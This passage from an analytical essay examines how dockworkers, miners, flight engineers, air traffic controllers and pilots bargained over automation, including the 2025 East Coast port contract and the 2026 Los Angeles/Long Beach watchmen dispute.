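A refusal by the whole union would have been harder to defeat, and the East and Gulf coasts show roughly what it might have achieved. Dockworkers there belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which was much more hostile to machines. Stowe, in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, found that every contract renewal in ten years had led to a strike and a court order, and all but one had led to a second strike. Boyden writes that these dockworkers kept crews of 18 for work that 12 people did on the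 West Coast, and that their strikes also set the pattern for wages in the West. Shippers still adopted containers on every coast.

Defenders of Bridges argue that the West Coast would have lost its trade if dockers had fought the machines. Air Freight News (2023) says the 1960 agreement helped western ports win the container traffic of the following decades, while resistance held back eastern ports. This is plausible, but the article also cites growing trade with Asia, which would have favoured Pacific ports anyway.

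Refusing to sell would therefore probably have preserved larger crews for some years, with frequent strikes, and then ended in a deal over containers anyway. The stronger criticism is that in 1966 the union took larger retirement payments when it could have asked employers to extend the guarantee to cover the years when its members would need it. The guarantee had cost employers very little so far, the ports were at their busiest, and employers needed the union's co-operation to bring in container ships.

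The miners had less to bargain with. Their industry employed 657,000 people in 1923 and had lost more than 40 percent of those jobs by 1950, before Lewis made his agreement. Coal customers could switch to oil or gas, whereas shippers had few other ways of getting goods across an ocean without longshoremen. If the union had insisted on keeping older methods and also raised wages, coal would have become more expensive and many mines would have closed. This is the best argument for what Lewis did, and it is a good one as far as machines are concerned.

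It doesn't justify how the union treated the miners who lost their jobs. A rule that gave every miner a pension in proportion to years worked would not have kept any machines out of the mines. It would have required a higher royalty or lower pensions for others, and the union chose to use its bargaining power to raise wages instead. Lewis could have asked for a smaller pay rise and more money for displaced miners, although the miners who voted for union officers and went on strike had little reason to want that.

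### Who gained?

The longshoremen and miners who kept their jobs gained most, though the longshoremen had lean years before the 1971 strike. Capital & Main sums up the favourable view of the dock agreement, which was that the workforce would shrink greatly but those who stayed would share in the profits from containers. By the late 1970s this was largely true. The longshoremen's basic wage was due to reach $8.37 an hour under the 1975 contract, up from $4.28 before the strike.

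Retired longshoremen gained too. Their full monthly pension rose from $115 in the early 1960s to $235 in 1966 and $350 in 1972, and they often received a lump sum as well. Weir claims that relatively few men lived to collect the first lump sum, but gives no count. A retired miner who qualified received $75 a month in 1961 and $150 in 1972.

B-men who held on until 1972 got half of the A-men's pay guarantee, and a later contract raised this to as much as 24 hours a week when there was money left over. Casual workers did their share of the heavy work but got nothing from the fund. Even in this union, some people lost their jobs. One longshoreman from Hilo, in Hawaii, told Weir that bulk loading and containers had cut the workforce at his port from 370 to 35. He was in the first group to go, in 1958, and got $850 to move his family to the mainland.

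On the West Coast docks, the largest group that lost out was people who were never hired. The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen in the union fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, mainly because employers did not replace those who left. About 5,000 people who might have had one of these jobs had to find other work, and nobody knows who they were. In coal, most of those who lost out were working miners who had to leave the industry while the union's wage was rising.

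Longshoremen as a group came out far better than miners. Employers' total spending on longshore labour rose from $98 million in 1960 to $187 million in 1977. Because prices doubled, this was a fall of about 7 percent in real terms, even though hours halved. In coal, the real value of total wages fell by more than half in eleven years. The ban on layoffs and the strike of 1971 account for part of this difference, but demand also differed. Cargo passing through West Coast ports almost tripled while the longshoremen's agreements were in force, while demand for coal fell in the miners' first decade.

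## What happened to flight engineers, air traffic controllers and pilots?

Once the unions had agreed, dock and mine owners could decide how many people a machine needed. Airlines cannot decide this themselves, because a government regulator sets the minimum crew for each type of plane. Striking flight engineers at one large airline lost their cockpit seats despite the apparent advantage that the law still required a flight engineer. The US government dismissed most of its air traffic controllers in a single week. Airline pilots, however, have worked with steadily improving autopilots for decades and remain among the best-paid workers in the country.

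### A job that a safety rule created

On piston-engined airliners, the flight engineer sat in the cockpit with the two pilots and watched the instruments for early signs of trouble in the engines and other systems. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), campaigned for this third crew member after a series of accidents in 1946 and 1947. Most airlines objected, but in 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1958, Eastern Air Lines alone employed about 600 flight engineers.

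The rule required somebody with a flight engineer's certificate, but it did not say whether that person should be a mechanic or a pilot. Some airlines used mechanics, who had their own union, the Flight Engineers' International Association. Others used pilots. Emergency Board No. 120's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1958) found that both arrangements had worked equally well on piston planes. (An emergency board is a panel that the president appoints to investigate a transport dispute, which also delays any strike.)

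Jets automated much of the flight engineer's work while giving the pilots more to do. The new planes had no propellers or cylinders to look after, and designers moved the fuel and fire controls to the pilots' panel. If one of the four generators failed, the crew got a warning and the other three carried the load. The pilots had to navigate through crowded airspace at over 500 miles an hour, in planes that burned fuel much faster when waiting at low altitude.

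The engineers' union wanted Eastern to require a mechanic's licence for the third seat and to keep engineers on large planes even if the regulator dropped its rule. ALPA wanted a pilot in the seat. Emergency Board No. 120 sided mostly with the pilots, noting that none of the engineer's duties at Eastern called for a mechanic's licence. It recommended that engineers on jets learn to fly and land the plane in an emergency, and that Eastern pay for the training. Those who didn't want to could stay on propeller planes, which included 40 new turboprops with 170 jobs.

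### Four people in the cockpit

Eastern's engineers rejected this and went on strike in November 1958. Time's *Two More Strikes?* had predicted that they would struggle to shut the airline down, because many of its planes had two engines and needed no engineer, and qualified pilots could stand in on the others. But Eastern stopped flying, and it gave in after 38 days. Time reported that the airline dropped its demand for pilot training and raised the engineers' pay by an average of $1,200 a year, bringing the top rate to $13,260.

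The airline also agreed to put a third pilot in its jets. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Flight Engineers Int. Ass'n, EAL Chap. v. Eastern Air Lines* (1962), federal rules required three people, but Eastern's contracts with the two unions added up to four. Either union could ground the jets, so Eastern paid both. Time's *The Coveted Seat* reports that the pilots wanted the extra place because larger, faster jets meant fewer flights, and a third pilot in each jet made up for some of the lost jobs. The head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), the new regulator, thought two pilots were enough and called the third a matter between the union and the airlines.

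The arrangement gave the airlines a strong reason to cut one crew member, and the engineers were easier to remove. A pilot could earn an engineer's certificate, but few mechanics could quickly become airline captains. If the third pilot had the certificate, the crew met the legal minimum without the mechanic. As early as 1958, the engineers' union accused ALPA of encouraging pilots to get the certificate to weaken the engineers' bargaining position.

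In early 1961, the federal board that oversees airline bargaining ruled that pilots and engineers at United Air Lines belonged to a single group for union purposes. Pilots would greatly outnumber engineers in any vote, so engineers at seven airlines walked out. President Kennedy ended the strike after five days by appointing a commission under the law professor Nathan Feinsinger. Emergency Board No. 146's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962) summarises its terms:

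- Jets would have a crew of three instead of four.
- Existing engineers would have first claim on the engineer's seat.
- Some of them could stay without pilot training during the transition, while the others needed a limited amount.
- Anyone hired as an engineer in future would have to be a qualified pilot.
- People who lost their jobs in the change would get severance pay.
- The two unions would merge.

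Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President Following Receipt of a Supplementary Report*, called these terms fair to all sides. They were good for engineers who already had the job but hurt mechanics who might have become engineers later, just as the dock agreements hurt people whom employers never hired. They also hurt the union, which would eventually be absorbed into a larger one. Emergency Board No. 144's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962) describes the Eastern engineers' fear of losing their separate status.

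The dispute was already costing the engineers money. By the spring of 1962, Eastern's engineers had gone more than three years without a general pay rise. Its captains had received 10.82 percent in their latest contract, and its copilots considerably more. At TWA, managers refused to discuss pay until the two unions agreed on who should sit in the cockpit.

TWA's engineers settled in June 1962. Eastern's engineers insisted that every future engineer hold a mechanic's licence, and went on strike on 23 June. During the strike, at talks in Washington, Eastern offered them the TWA settlement, but they refused to drop the licence requirement. On 17 July, Eastern withdrew its earlier offers and gave the union until the next evening to accept new ones, after which it would deal with engineers individually. It then resumed flying with pilots in the engineers' seats, and the engineers' union lost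 its place at the airline. The strike was essentially a dispute between rival unions, as the appeals judge Wright said, but it was also a strike by people whom Eastern could now replace. The law still required a flight engineer on Eastern's jets and four-engined propeller planes, but this helped the strikers very little.

### Two crew members or three?

In 1965 the FAA stopped using weight to decide crew size for new designs and began to consider the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Planes already approved for a crew of three, such as the Boeing 707, kept the third seat. So did some later designs, including the first Boeing 747s, and large airlines still flew planes with an engineer's seat in the 2000s.

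By then, most new engineers were pilots at the start of their careers, who could move to another cockpit seat when airlines removed the engineer's. They were also cheaper. As early as 1958, Emergency Board No. 120 had noted that airlines with pilot-engineers paid them less than other airlines paid mechanics, because the pilot-engineers were training for a better job.

The law required only two people to fly the 737, but pilots used their contracts to keep a third. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes the history. Arbitrators gave United's pilots a three-person crew in 1970, for the length of their next contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. The airlines then eliminated the third position one by one. Frontier's pilots gave it up in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over it in 1977 and accepted two-person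 crews in 1979. United flew its 737s with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

That year President Reagan appointed the task force ALPA had demanded. Cleared to Dream's *Flying the Line, Vol. 2*, a history of the union, describes how its president, J.J. O'Donnell, spent millions of dollars preparing members for a national shutdown he never meant to carry out. O'Donnell had worked quietly for Reagan's election and believed the threat would produce an official inquiry. The threat did produce one, but the inquiry found against the union.

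The pilots argued that a third person could watch for other planes, share the work at busy times, and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers replied that automatic systems had removed most of the work, and that a bored third person could distract the other two. McLucas and colleagues found no safety reason for a third crew member on the new DC-9-80, and expected the Boeing 757 and 767 to be safe with two if they passed their tests. In 1980, planes with two-person crews made 42 percent of scheduled US passenger departures, and there was no fatal accident in more than four million scheduled passenger flights.

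One accident-free year is too short to show which crew size is safer, and the longer studies disagreed. A study by United and ALPA found that the third person helped spot more traffic, while Boeing found that two-person jets had the better safety record. A critic at Western Airlines reclassified the accidents and got the opposite result. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. But the airlines only had to prove that the third person added nothing, not that two people were safer than three. After 1981, the pilots stopped winning a third cockpit seat on new planes.

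### The controllers' strike of 1981

A month after the task force reported, the union of federal air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter work week. Controllers used radar and radio to keep planes apart, and no machine could do that without them. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System* reports that about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers, or 66 percent, walked out.

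Strikes by federal employees were illegal. Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, then dismissed those who refused. EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike* records that he also barred them from being rehired. The ban lasted until 1993. Unlike private-sector strikers who are permanently replaced, the dismissed controllers had no right to return when jobs opened up.

According to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*, about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike, and some 500 people from the armed forces kept the system going, less than a third of the normal workforce. The FAA ordered the 22 largest airports to halve scheduled flights for at least a month, but nationwide capacity for scheduled airline flights ranged from 75 to 83 percent of its level before the strike. Each person therefore handled more than twice as many airline flights as before,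 although the FAA also restricted private flying and many controllers worked much longer hours.

Technology made some of this possible. Computers already labelled each plane on the radar screen and passed its flight plan from one centre to the next, and planners could hold planes on the ground until there was room for them in the air. But controllers had used the same equipment before the strike, and a person still had to give the instructions. The FAA planned to triple the number of controllers it trained each year, from 1,800, which suggests that machines had not made the strikers unnecessary.

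The shortage lasted for years. *Aviation Safety* (1986), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the system still had fewer controllers than before the August 1981 strike, and that only 66 percent of them were fully qualified, against a target of 75 percent. GAO recommended limiting traffic until staffing and overtime improved. The Flight Safety Foundation, which GAO consulted, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. The government therefore lacked an adequate substitute for the strikers and had accepted several years of fewer flights, heavy overtime and, apparently, a smaller margin of safety.

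A private company might not have held out against the strike, because it would have lost its own revenue. The controllers' employer was also the safety regulator, so it could cut flights to match the staff it had, and the immediate losses fell on airlines and passengers. Established airlines may have minded less than new ones. Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers’ Strike* argued that limiting each airline to a share of its old schedule could put the new low-fare airlines out of business, just as they were beginning to take customers from the established ones.

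The strike is therefore a poor example of workers losing to automation. The controllers did a bottleneck task, and replacing them took years. They lost because the government could legally dismiss them all at once and had enough supervisors and other staff to get through the first few weeks.

### Why automation did not make pilots cheap

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of US airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers at $226,600 in May 2024, more than four times the median for all workers. Autopilots, computers and navigation systems have taken over much of what pilots did by hand in the 1950s. Pilots meet most of the Hicks-Marshall conditions for raising pay, but some less common features of aviation also protect them.

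The first is a pay formula that rewarded pilots for flying more productive planes. In the 1950s, pay at Eastern depended partly on a plane's speed and weight and the miles flown. The engineers' contract used the same kind of formula as the pilots', and paid them one cent an hour for every 1,000 pounds the plane weighed. That came to $1.25 an hour on a 125,000-pound piston-engined DC-7B, and would come to $2.65 on a 265,000-pound jet. Unlike the coal miners' royalty, this money went directly to those still working.

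Certification made experienced pilots scarce whenever the technology changed, because a captain needs a separate qualification for each type of large plane. Cleared to Dream's *Flying the Line, Vol. 1* describes a 1960 strike by the 140 pilots of Southern Airways, a small airline. Southern flew only the old DC-3, which many unemployed pilots were qualified to fly, and it kept operating with replacements for two years. Pilots believed that the small airlines had deliberately provoked the strike before they bought newer planes. Once those arrived, the only pilots qualified to fly them at short notice would be union members. A new machine can therefore strengthen workers' bargaining power while nobody outside the company knows how to use it.

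Grounded planes are also expensive. In 1958 a new jet cost over $5 million, and an airline cannot sell today's empty seats next week. When American Airlines' pilots went on strike that December, one of them said in Time's *Flights Canceled* that pickets were pointless because nobody else could fly the planes. American had already offered to raise the pay of pilots with eight years' service from $19,200 a year to $28,000. The union asked for $27,500, but for 75 hours of flying a month instead of 85. That was about 11 percent more per hour, and it would have created work for more pilots. To reduce such pressure, airlines made a pact to support each other financially during strikes, which raised their disagreement income.

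Seniority has a more mixed effect. A pilot's pay, plane and schedule depend on years of service at one airline, and a captain who moves to another usually starts again at the bottom. Pilots therefore lose so much by resigning that their threat to do so is weak. Cleared to Dream describes Dick Russell, a pilot who lost his job when Braniff went bankrupt in 1982 and found that no other work would pay nearly as well. Most of a senior pilot's high pay is therefore economic rent. It depends on a union that can stop the whole airline, and the pilot loses it if the airline fails.

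### One pilot at the controls

The argument over crew size is now about the second pilot. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns to rest. Airbus and Dassault have studied extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would manage the cruise alone while the other slept. This could reduce the number of pilots on long flights to two. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight.

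Supporters of letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps argue that modern planes do most of the routine work in that phase, that better aids could warn a lone pilot of mistakes, and that planned sleep in a proper bunk might leave crews less tired. They also point out that pilots predicted danger when airlines removed the third cockpit seat, but safety kept improving.

The pilots reply that a second pilot does a different job from an engineer. ALPA argues that one pilot checks the other for errors and can take over immediately if the other becomes ill. In Cleared to Dream's *Reduced Crew Operations*, the union says that when pilots respond to a malfunction in flight, 99.9994 percent of cases end without an accident. The figure is good evidence that pilots are useful, but it doesn't show how one would do alone, because those crews had at least two. The union's case is also a little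 weaker because it once defended a third person in the 737 cockpit. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* acknowledges this and says that the union changed its view after rigorous testing.

In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study it had commissioned on leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. The researchers concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The main problems were illness, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checking. The agency turned to "smart cockpit" technology that might make two-pilot flights safer. This was a serious setback for the manufacturers, but the same technology could later support the case for one pilot.

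### Does a law protect workers better than a contract?

These disputes allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of protection:

| Requirement | Basis | Who could fill the seat | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer on planes over 80,000 pounds | Federal rule | Anyone with the certificate | 1948–1965 for new designs, much longer on older ones |
| Mechanic's licence for Eastern's engineers | Contract | Mechanics only | Until the 1962 strike |
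| Third crew member on United's 737s | Contract and arbitration | Pilots | 1968–1981 |
| Second pilot on larger airliners | Federal rule | Qualified pilots | Since 1931 |

The legal requirements lasted longer than those pilots won in contracts. This is partly because a law binds every airline, so no competitor can save money by flying with a smaller crew. Pilots had won the third seat on the 737 only at some airlines, and each airline that dropped it made it more expensive for the others to keep. A law also stays in force after a contract expires. *Single-pilot airline operations* points out that Britain's two-pilot rule for larger passenger planes is in legislation, so an airline and its pilots cannot agree to ignore it.

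The comparison partly reflects how much each job was needed. Regulators may have kept the second pilot for so long because planes needed one, in which case the rule explains less of why the job survived. The flight engineer is a better test of the rule's effect. Airlines had to carry an engineer on the Boeing 707, but the US Air Force, which the rule did not bind, flew the KC-135, a closely related tanker, without one. So the law preserved a job that the technology no longer clearly required.

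But a legal requirement to employ workers strengthens their bargaining position only if they may lawfully refuse to work and few other people are qualified to replace them. The 1948 rule required someone in the third seat, and Eastern's contract said it would be a mechanic. When the mechanics went on strike, the airline could meet the rule with pilots. The controllers' work was just as necessary, but the law prohibited them from striking. Pilots usually meet both conditions, although an emergency board can delay their strikes.

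Job protections in laws and contracts also end in different ways. A regulator can drop a rule when the safety evidence changes, without paying the workers anything, and McLucas and colleagues' report shows how hard it is for a union to win when safety is the only question. To remove a contract term, an employer usually has to offer something or survive a strike. United's pilots kept their third crew member for 13 years after the FAA decided that the 737 was safe without one. It was therefore sensible for Eastern's engineers to demand a contract in 1958 that would outlast the federal rule, even though they later lost the strike that might have kept them in the cockpit.

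## What have dockworkers won on automation since 2024?

No safety rule requires ports to employ dockworkers, so their jobs depend on their contracts and on how much a stoppage would cost. In early 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a 62 percent pay rise and a ban on fully automated terminals until 2030. The contract still allows employers to install more partly automated cranes, although many people took it for a ban on all automation.

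### Ships that cannot wait

A container terminal backs up quickly when work stops, because ships cannot unload and trucks cannot collect the containers already in the yard. *Possible Strike Looms Over Ports of LA, Long Beach Amid Labor Talks* (2026) cites the economist John Martin, who expected the losses from a strike to grow faster with each day it lasted. Port employers publicised his analysis, so they knew what a stoppage could cost.

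A ship-to-shore crane usually lifts containers between the ship and the quay, and a yard crane stacks them until a truck or train takes them away. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes the semi-automated yard cranes at Bayonne, New Jersey. Each crane travels part of its path by itself, and a worker watching on video lifts and places the container. One worker can therefore look after several cranes, while a conventional crane needs at least one operator of its own. At a fully automated terminal, such as Long Beach Container Terminal in California, the cranes and trucks have no operators.

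Labor Notes adds that employers want such equipment partly to blunt the effect of strikes. In bargaining terms, it would raise their disagreement income.

### A strike over pay, then talks about machines

On 1 October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at 36 ports from Maine to Texas, in their first coastwide strike since 1977. Labor Notes reports 20,000 strikers and Fortune (2025) reports 45,000. The larger figure probably includes members who do not handle containers. President Biden declined to seek a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which Nixon had used against the 1971 West Coast strike, so employers could not count on the government to reopen the ports.

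The employers gave way on pay after a three-day strike. The top hourly rate would rise from $39 to $63 over six years, with $15 of the $24 increase coming by October 2026. But the raise depended on reaching an agreement about automation by 15 January 2025, and members would not receive it until the whole contract was complete. A second strike would have put that money at risk, so the union also had a reason to compromise on automation.

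Talks about technology broke down in November. The ILA had said it would not accept full or partial automation. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), replied in *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) that most ports had no new land, so they could handle more cargo only by packing more containers into the same space.

In December, president-elect Donald Trump met the union's president, Harold Daggett, and its vice-president, Daggett's son Dennis, and publicly opposed automation that threatened dockworkers' jobs. The union and employers resumed talks on 7 January and reached a deal the next day. Harold Daggett gave Trump full credit for it. Trump's support probably helped, because a strike on 15 January would have continued into his presidency, and employers could no longer expect him to end it on their terms. But the union had good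 reason to flatter an incoming president, and it did not get the ban on partial automation it had demanded.

Members approved the contract on 25 February 2025 with nearly 99 percent in favour, according to the International Longshoremen's Association's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The union promised "full protections against automation" in the same announcement, which may be why people came to believe it had kept automation out.

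### What the contract allows

USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until 30 September 2030, is more permissive than that:

| Equipment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling machines "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Banned |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Allowed with their current staffing |
| New yard cranes, including remotely operated ones | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time |
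| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing and protections, or an arbitrator decides |

S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract already prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, so the ban on full automation was not a new gain. The union's more important achievement was the staffing rule for new yard cranes. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has. If one person could otherwise run three of them, the port would need 12 operators for the new cranes. Under the contract, it needs 36 whenever it is serving ships and trucks together. The number depends on local talks when the port is serving only ships, and the contract sets no minimum when it is serving only trucks.

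The hiring requirement in the signed contract is narrower than early reports suggested. The contract contains no general duty to hire, and its sample letter for employers who want to introduce a machine lets them state that the machine "will not" create new work. Fortune had quoted an anonymous source who said that ports would have to hire new workers whenever they introduced technology. Labor Notes, writing before the text was public, had reported one additional job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in place.

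The union now has a better chance to influence decisions about new equipment. *The ILA's Fight Against Automation*, the union's own account, describes an earlier contract that required 120 days' notice, after which employers could install more or less what they liked. Now an employer must complete a three-stage procedure before it buys anything. Local talks may take up to 120 days, a joint committee then has 30 days to settle what remains, and any dispute still open must go to an arbitrator within another 30. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may stop work.

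The ILA has a firm veto only over the equipment that the contract bans. It can delay other machines and argue for better terms, but an arbitrator makes the final decision. Suppose a machine would save an employer $1 million a year. The employer would pay up to about $500,000, plus the expected cost of arbitration, to avoid a six-month delay. If the union could refuse the machine until 2030, its consent would be worth several times as much.

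Employers also won a stricter hours requirement for raises. They had complained about absenteeism, and Daggett told members that no-shows had to stop. A new dockworker starts at $27 an hour, or $30 from October 2026, and moves up to the top rate over four qualifying years. A year now counts only if the person works 800 hours, up from 700.

### A royalty from an earlier machine

The contract also preserves a royalty that dates from the arrival of containers. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid it on each ton of containerised cargo that ILA members do not pack or unpack themselves. Two royalties of $1 a ton, from 1960 and 1977, now provide cash for dockworkers, and a third, from 1971, pays for health care. Employers had been keeping half of the money above a certain tonnage, and Labor Notes reports that the new deal returns all of it to the workers. At busy ports, this could be worth tens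 of thousands of dollars a year to each worker.

The ILA has renewed the 1960 royalty for more than six decades. It is still $1 a ton, although consumer prices are more than ten times as high as in 1960, but it remains valuable because container traffic has grown so much. The cash goes only to dockworkers who still work enough to qualify, so workers displaced by containers get none of it.

The union has its own financial stake in tonnage because it takes 10 percent of members' royalties in dues but only 0.9 percent of their regular income. A member with $100,000 in wages and $20,000 in royalties would pay $900 on the wages and $2,000 on the royalties. The union's income can therefore rise with traffic even if fewer of its members handle it.

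### The watchmen of Los Angeles and Long Beach

In the autumn of 2026, a much smaller group showed how few workers it can take to stop a port. About 250 watchmen check identification at terminal gates in Los Angeles and Long Beach, patrol the terminals and report safety problems. They belong to Local 26 of the ILWU, the West Coast dockers' union, and make up about 2 percent of the union's workforce at the two ports. Schuler (2026) reported in *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* that the six container terminals where they work handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, including about 85 percent of Long Beach's and 33 percent of Los Angeles's.

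The watchmen's leverage came less from their own task than from other workers' solidarity. Employers could perhaps have found other people to check identity cards, but they could not have replaced the thousands of longshoremen, clerks and foremen who were expected to refuse to cross a picket line. Local 26 asked other maritime unions for this support in a letter of 23 October, quoted in *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals* (Schuler, 2026).

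The letter named Long Beach Container Terminal among the places a strike would affect. The terminal's cranes and trucks need no operators, but it still needs people at the gate and elsewhere, and if they went on strike, the machines could stop too. Automating most of a terminal therefore doesn't raise the employer's disagreement income much if the remaining workers can still shut it down.

The timing also suited the watchmen. Their contract had expired in July 2025, and they had been working under a series of extensions. By October 2026 the ports were having their busiest year on record, with holiday goods on the way. The two ports handled more than 31 percent of US containerised cargo, according to *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo* (Donegan, 2026). The union postponed its deadline from 1 November to the early hours of 21 November, and more than 110 trade groups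 urged both sides to keep talking.

They reached a tentative agreement on 21 November with a federal mediator's help and without a strike. Members still had to vote on it, and neither side immediately disclosed the terms. According to *Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports* (2026), the employers' last reported offer would have raised average annual earnings for full-time watchmen from just over $170,000 to $198,000 and included a one-time bonus of $3,200 and pensions of up to $93,200 a year.

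The offer shows why workers benefit when their pay is a small part of an employer's costs. If all 250 watchmen work full time, the raise comes to about $7 million a year. Their terminals handled about 6.2 million containers in 2025, so the raise adds roughly $1.13 per container. Employers had far more to lose from a closed terminal than from the raise, though they may also have worried about what larger groups of dockworkers would demand next.

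Public discussion of the dispute hardly touched on automation. In *Barragán Calls for ILWU and Shipping Companies to Reach New Labor Agreement* (2026), Nanette Barragán, a member of Congress, said the watchmen deserved "protections against automation". The employers' published offer dealt with pay, health care and pensions. The dispute is good evidence that a few remaining workers can have a great deal of leverage, but it doesn't show that they used it to keep machines out.

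### What happened where the robots came

The ILWU is in a weaker position on automation than its eastern counterpart because it has agreed to let employers use machines since the 1960 agreement. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents West Coast employers, quotes the current contract in a fact sheet. The contract forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices and accepts that robotic terminals will displace longshore workers.

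The number of dockworkers displaced by automation is disputed. S&P Global reports that a union video claimed automation had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Maersk, a shipping company that uses automated equipment at Pier 400 in Los Angeles, replied that the number of longshoremen working in the two ports had grown from an earlier total of 7,331.

Both could be right, because Maersk's figures cover conventional terminals as well as automated ones and count anyone paid for even one hour. If automation removed 600 jobs and growing trade created 800 elsewhere in the ports, the total would rise by 200 even though each automated terminal employed fewer people. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare hours worked per container at similar terminals with and without the machines.

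Employers often point to Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore as automated ports that the United States should imitate. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* notes that new terminals such as Rotterdam's Maasvlakte II have more robots and fewer people. Fewer people per container means higher output per worker, but it doesn't show that ships spend less time in port. Ports also differ in their land, opening hours and cargo, so an automated port may be fast for other reasons.

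Eastern ports in the United States have evidently been able to compete without full automation. West Coast employers are allowed to build fully automated terminals and East Coast employers are not, yet western ports have been losing market share to eastern ones (Journal of Commerce, 2026). Many other things also affect where importers send their cargo, including how much they fear a strike.

USMX's argument about land is more convincing, because cranes that stack containers closely fit more into an existing yard. But this may not require removing the operator. An appendix to the ILA contract states that people using cameras, sensors and anti-sway controls can place containers as precisely as automated cranes, even with gaps of two inches. Employers signed the appendix as part of a compromise, so it is weak evidence about performance, but it shows they were willing to expand under those terms.

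The terminal operator DP World plans to introduce automated trucks at its four Australian container terminals. The Maritime Union of Australia says this could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, about 60 percent of the company's dockers. The union's members cannot legally strike until their contract expires in 2028. The union has instead asked for a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs are at risk, and has run advertisements calling for government controls on AI at work.

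A report that the campaign group CICTAR prepared with the union, described in The Maritime Executive, found that dockers' share of DP World's Australian revenue had fallen from about half to about a third since 2019. Automated trucks cannot have caused this, because the company had not yet introduced them. Revenue had risen because DP World charged more for moving containers on the land side. If total pay had stayed the same while revenue grew by half, the workers' share would have fallen by this much. The figures suggest that dockers were already getting little of the company's growth before the trucks arrived.

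West Coast dockworkers also have a contract that gives them little power to refuse machines, and they have turned to politics as well. They have fought automation at port commissions and in California's legislature, where employers prevailed in October 2025. In Washington State, members of their union, the ILWU, supported a bill to stop the state from paying for port automation (Angell 2026, *A line in the sand*). Employers could still buy the machines with their own money under such a law. The union can next bargain for the whole coast when its contract expires on 1 July 2028, two weeks before the Los Angeles Olympics.

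### Who pays for the dockworkers' gains?

Critics of port unions argue that dockworkers take their gains from consumers and from other workers, many of whom earn much less. Part of this is true. Shipping companies can pass higher labour costs on to importers, and importers can pass them on to households that had no say in the ILA's contract.

The amounts for pay alone are small. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) reports that Daggett valued the contract at about $35 billion, nearly twice the previous one. That makes the increase about $17 billion over six years. If consumers paid all of it, each US household would pay a little over $20 a year. They probably won't, because some of the money comes from shipping companies that had just had very profitable years.

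Staffing rules are harder to defend than high wages. Suppose an operator earns $54 an hour, could earn $30 elsewhere, and sits beside a crane that would work just as well without them. The $24 difference is rent, which moves from the employer or its customers to the worker without making the country poorer. But the country loses the $30 of work the operator could be doing elsewhere each hour. Without the rule, the employer would save $54 and the operator would lose $24, so the employer could compensate the operator in full and still keep $30. This is an argument for a buy-out rather than for removing the operator without compensation, which would leave them with the loss while others benefited. It assumes that the operator would find another job quickly.

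Consumers might see little of the savings from automation anyway. CICTAR, a pro-union group, argues that DP World would employ fewer people, keep its charges the same and take the difference as profit. Despite the group's leanings, its argument is plausible where cargo owners have few other terminals. The critics have a better case where terminals compete for the same ships, because lower costs should eventually bring lower charges.

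Their argument about stoppages is stronger. If the watchmen had gone on strike, truck drivers would have lost work, retailers would have missed part of the holiday season, and thousands of dockworkers would have given up wages to support a contract that did not cover them. Schuler points out that the $885 billion figure employers often cite, for economic activity connected with the six terminals, is not an estimate of what a strike would cost. The losses would still have been far greater than the $7 million a year that employers had offered the watchmen, and most would have fallen on people who were not part of the talks.

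## What have the Hollywood unions' AI clauses secured?

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won detailed limits on how film and television studios could use it. When their unions bargained again in 2026, the technology was much better, and nobody went on strike. The studios agreed to pay far more for health insurance but refused to set a fixed price for using an AI-generated actor instead of a person.

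Three unions took part in both rounds: the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA). The large studios and streaming services bargain with each through a single group, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP).

### What writers won in 2023

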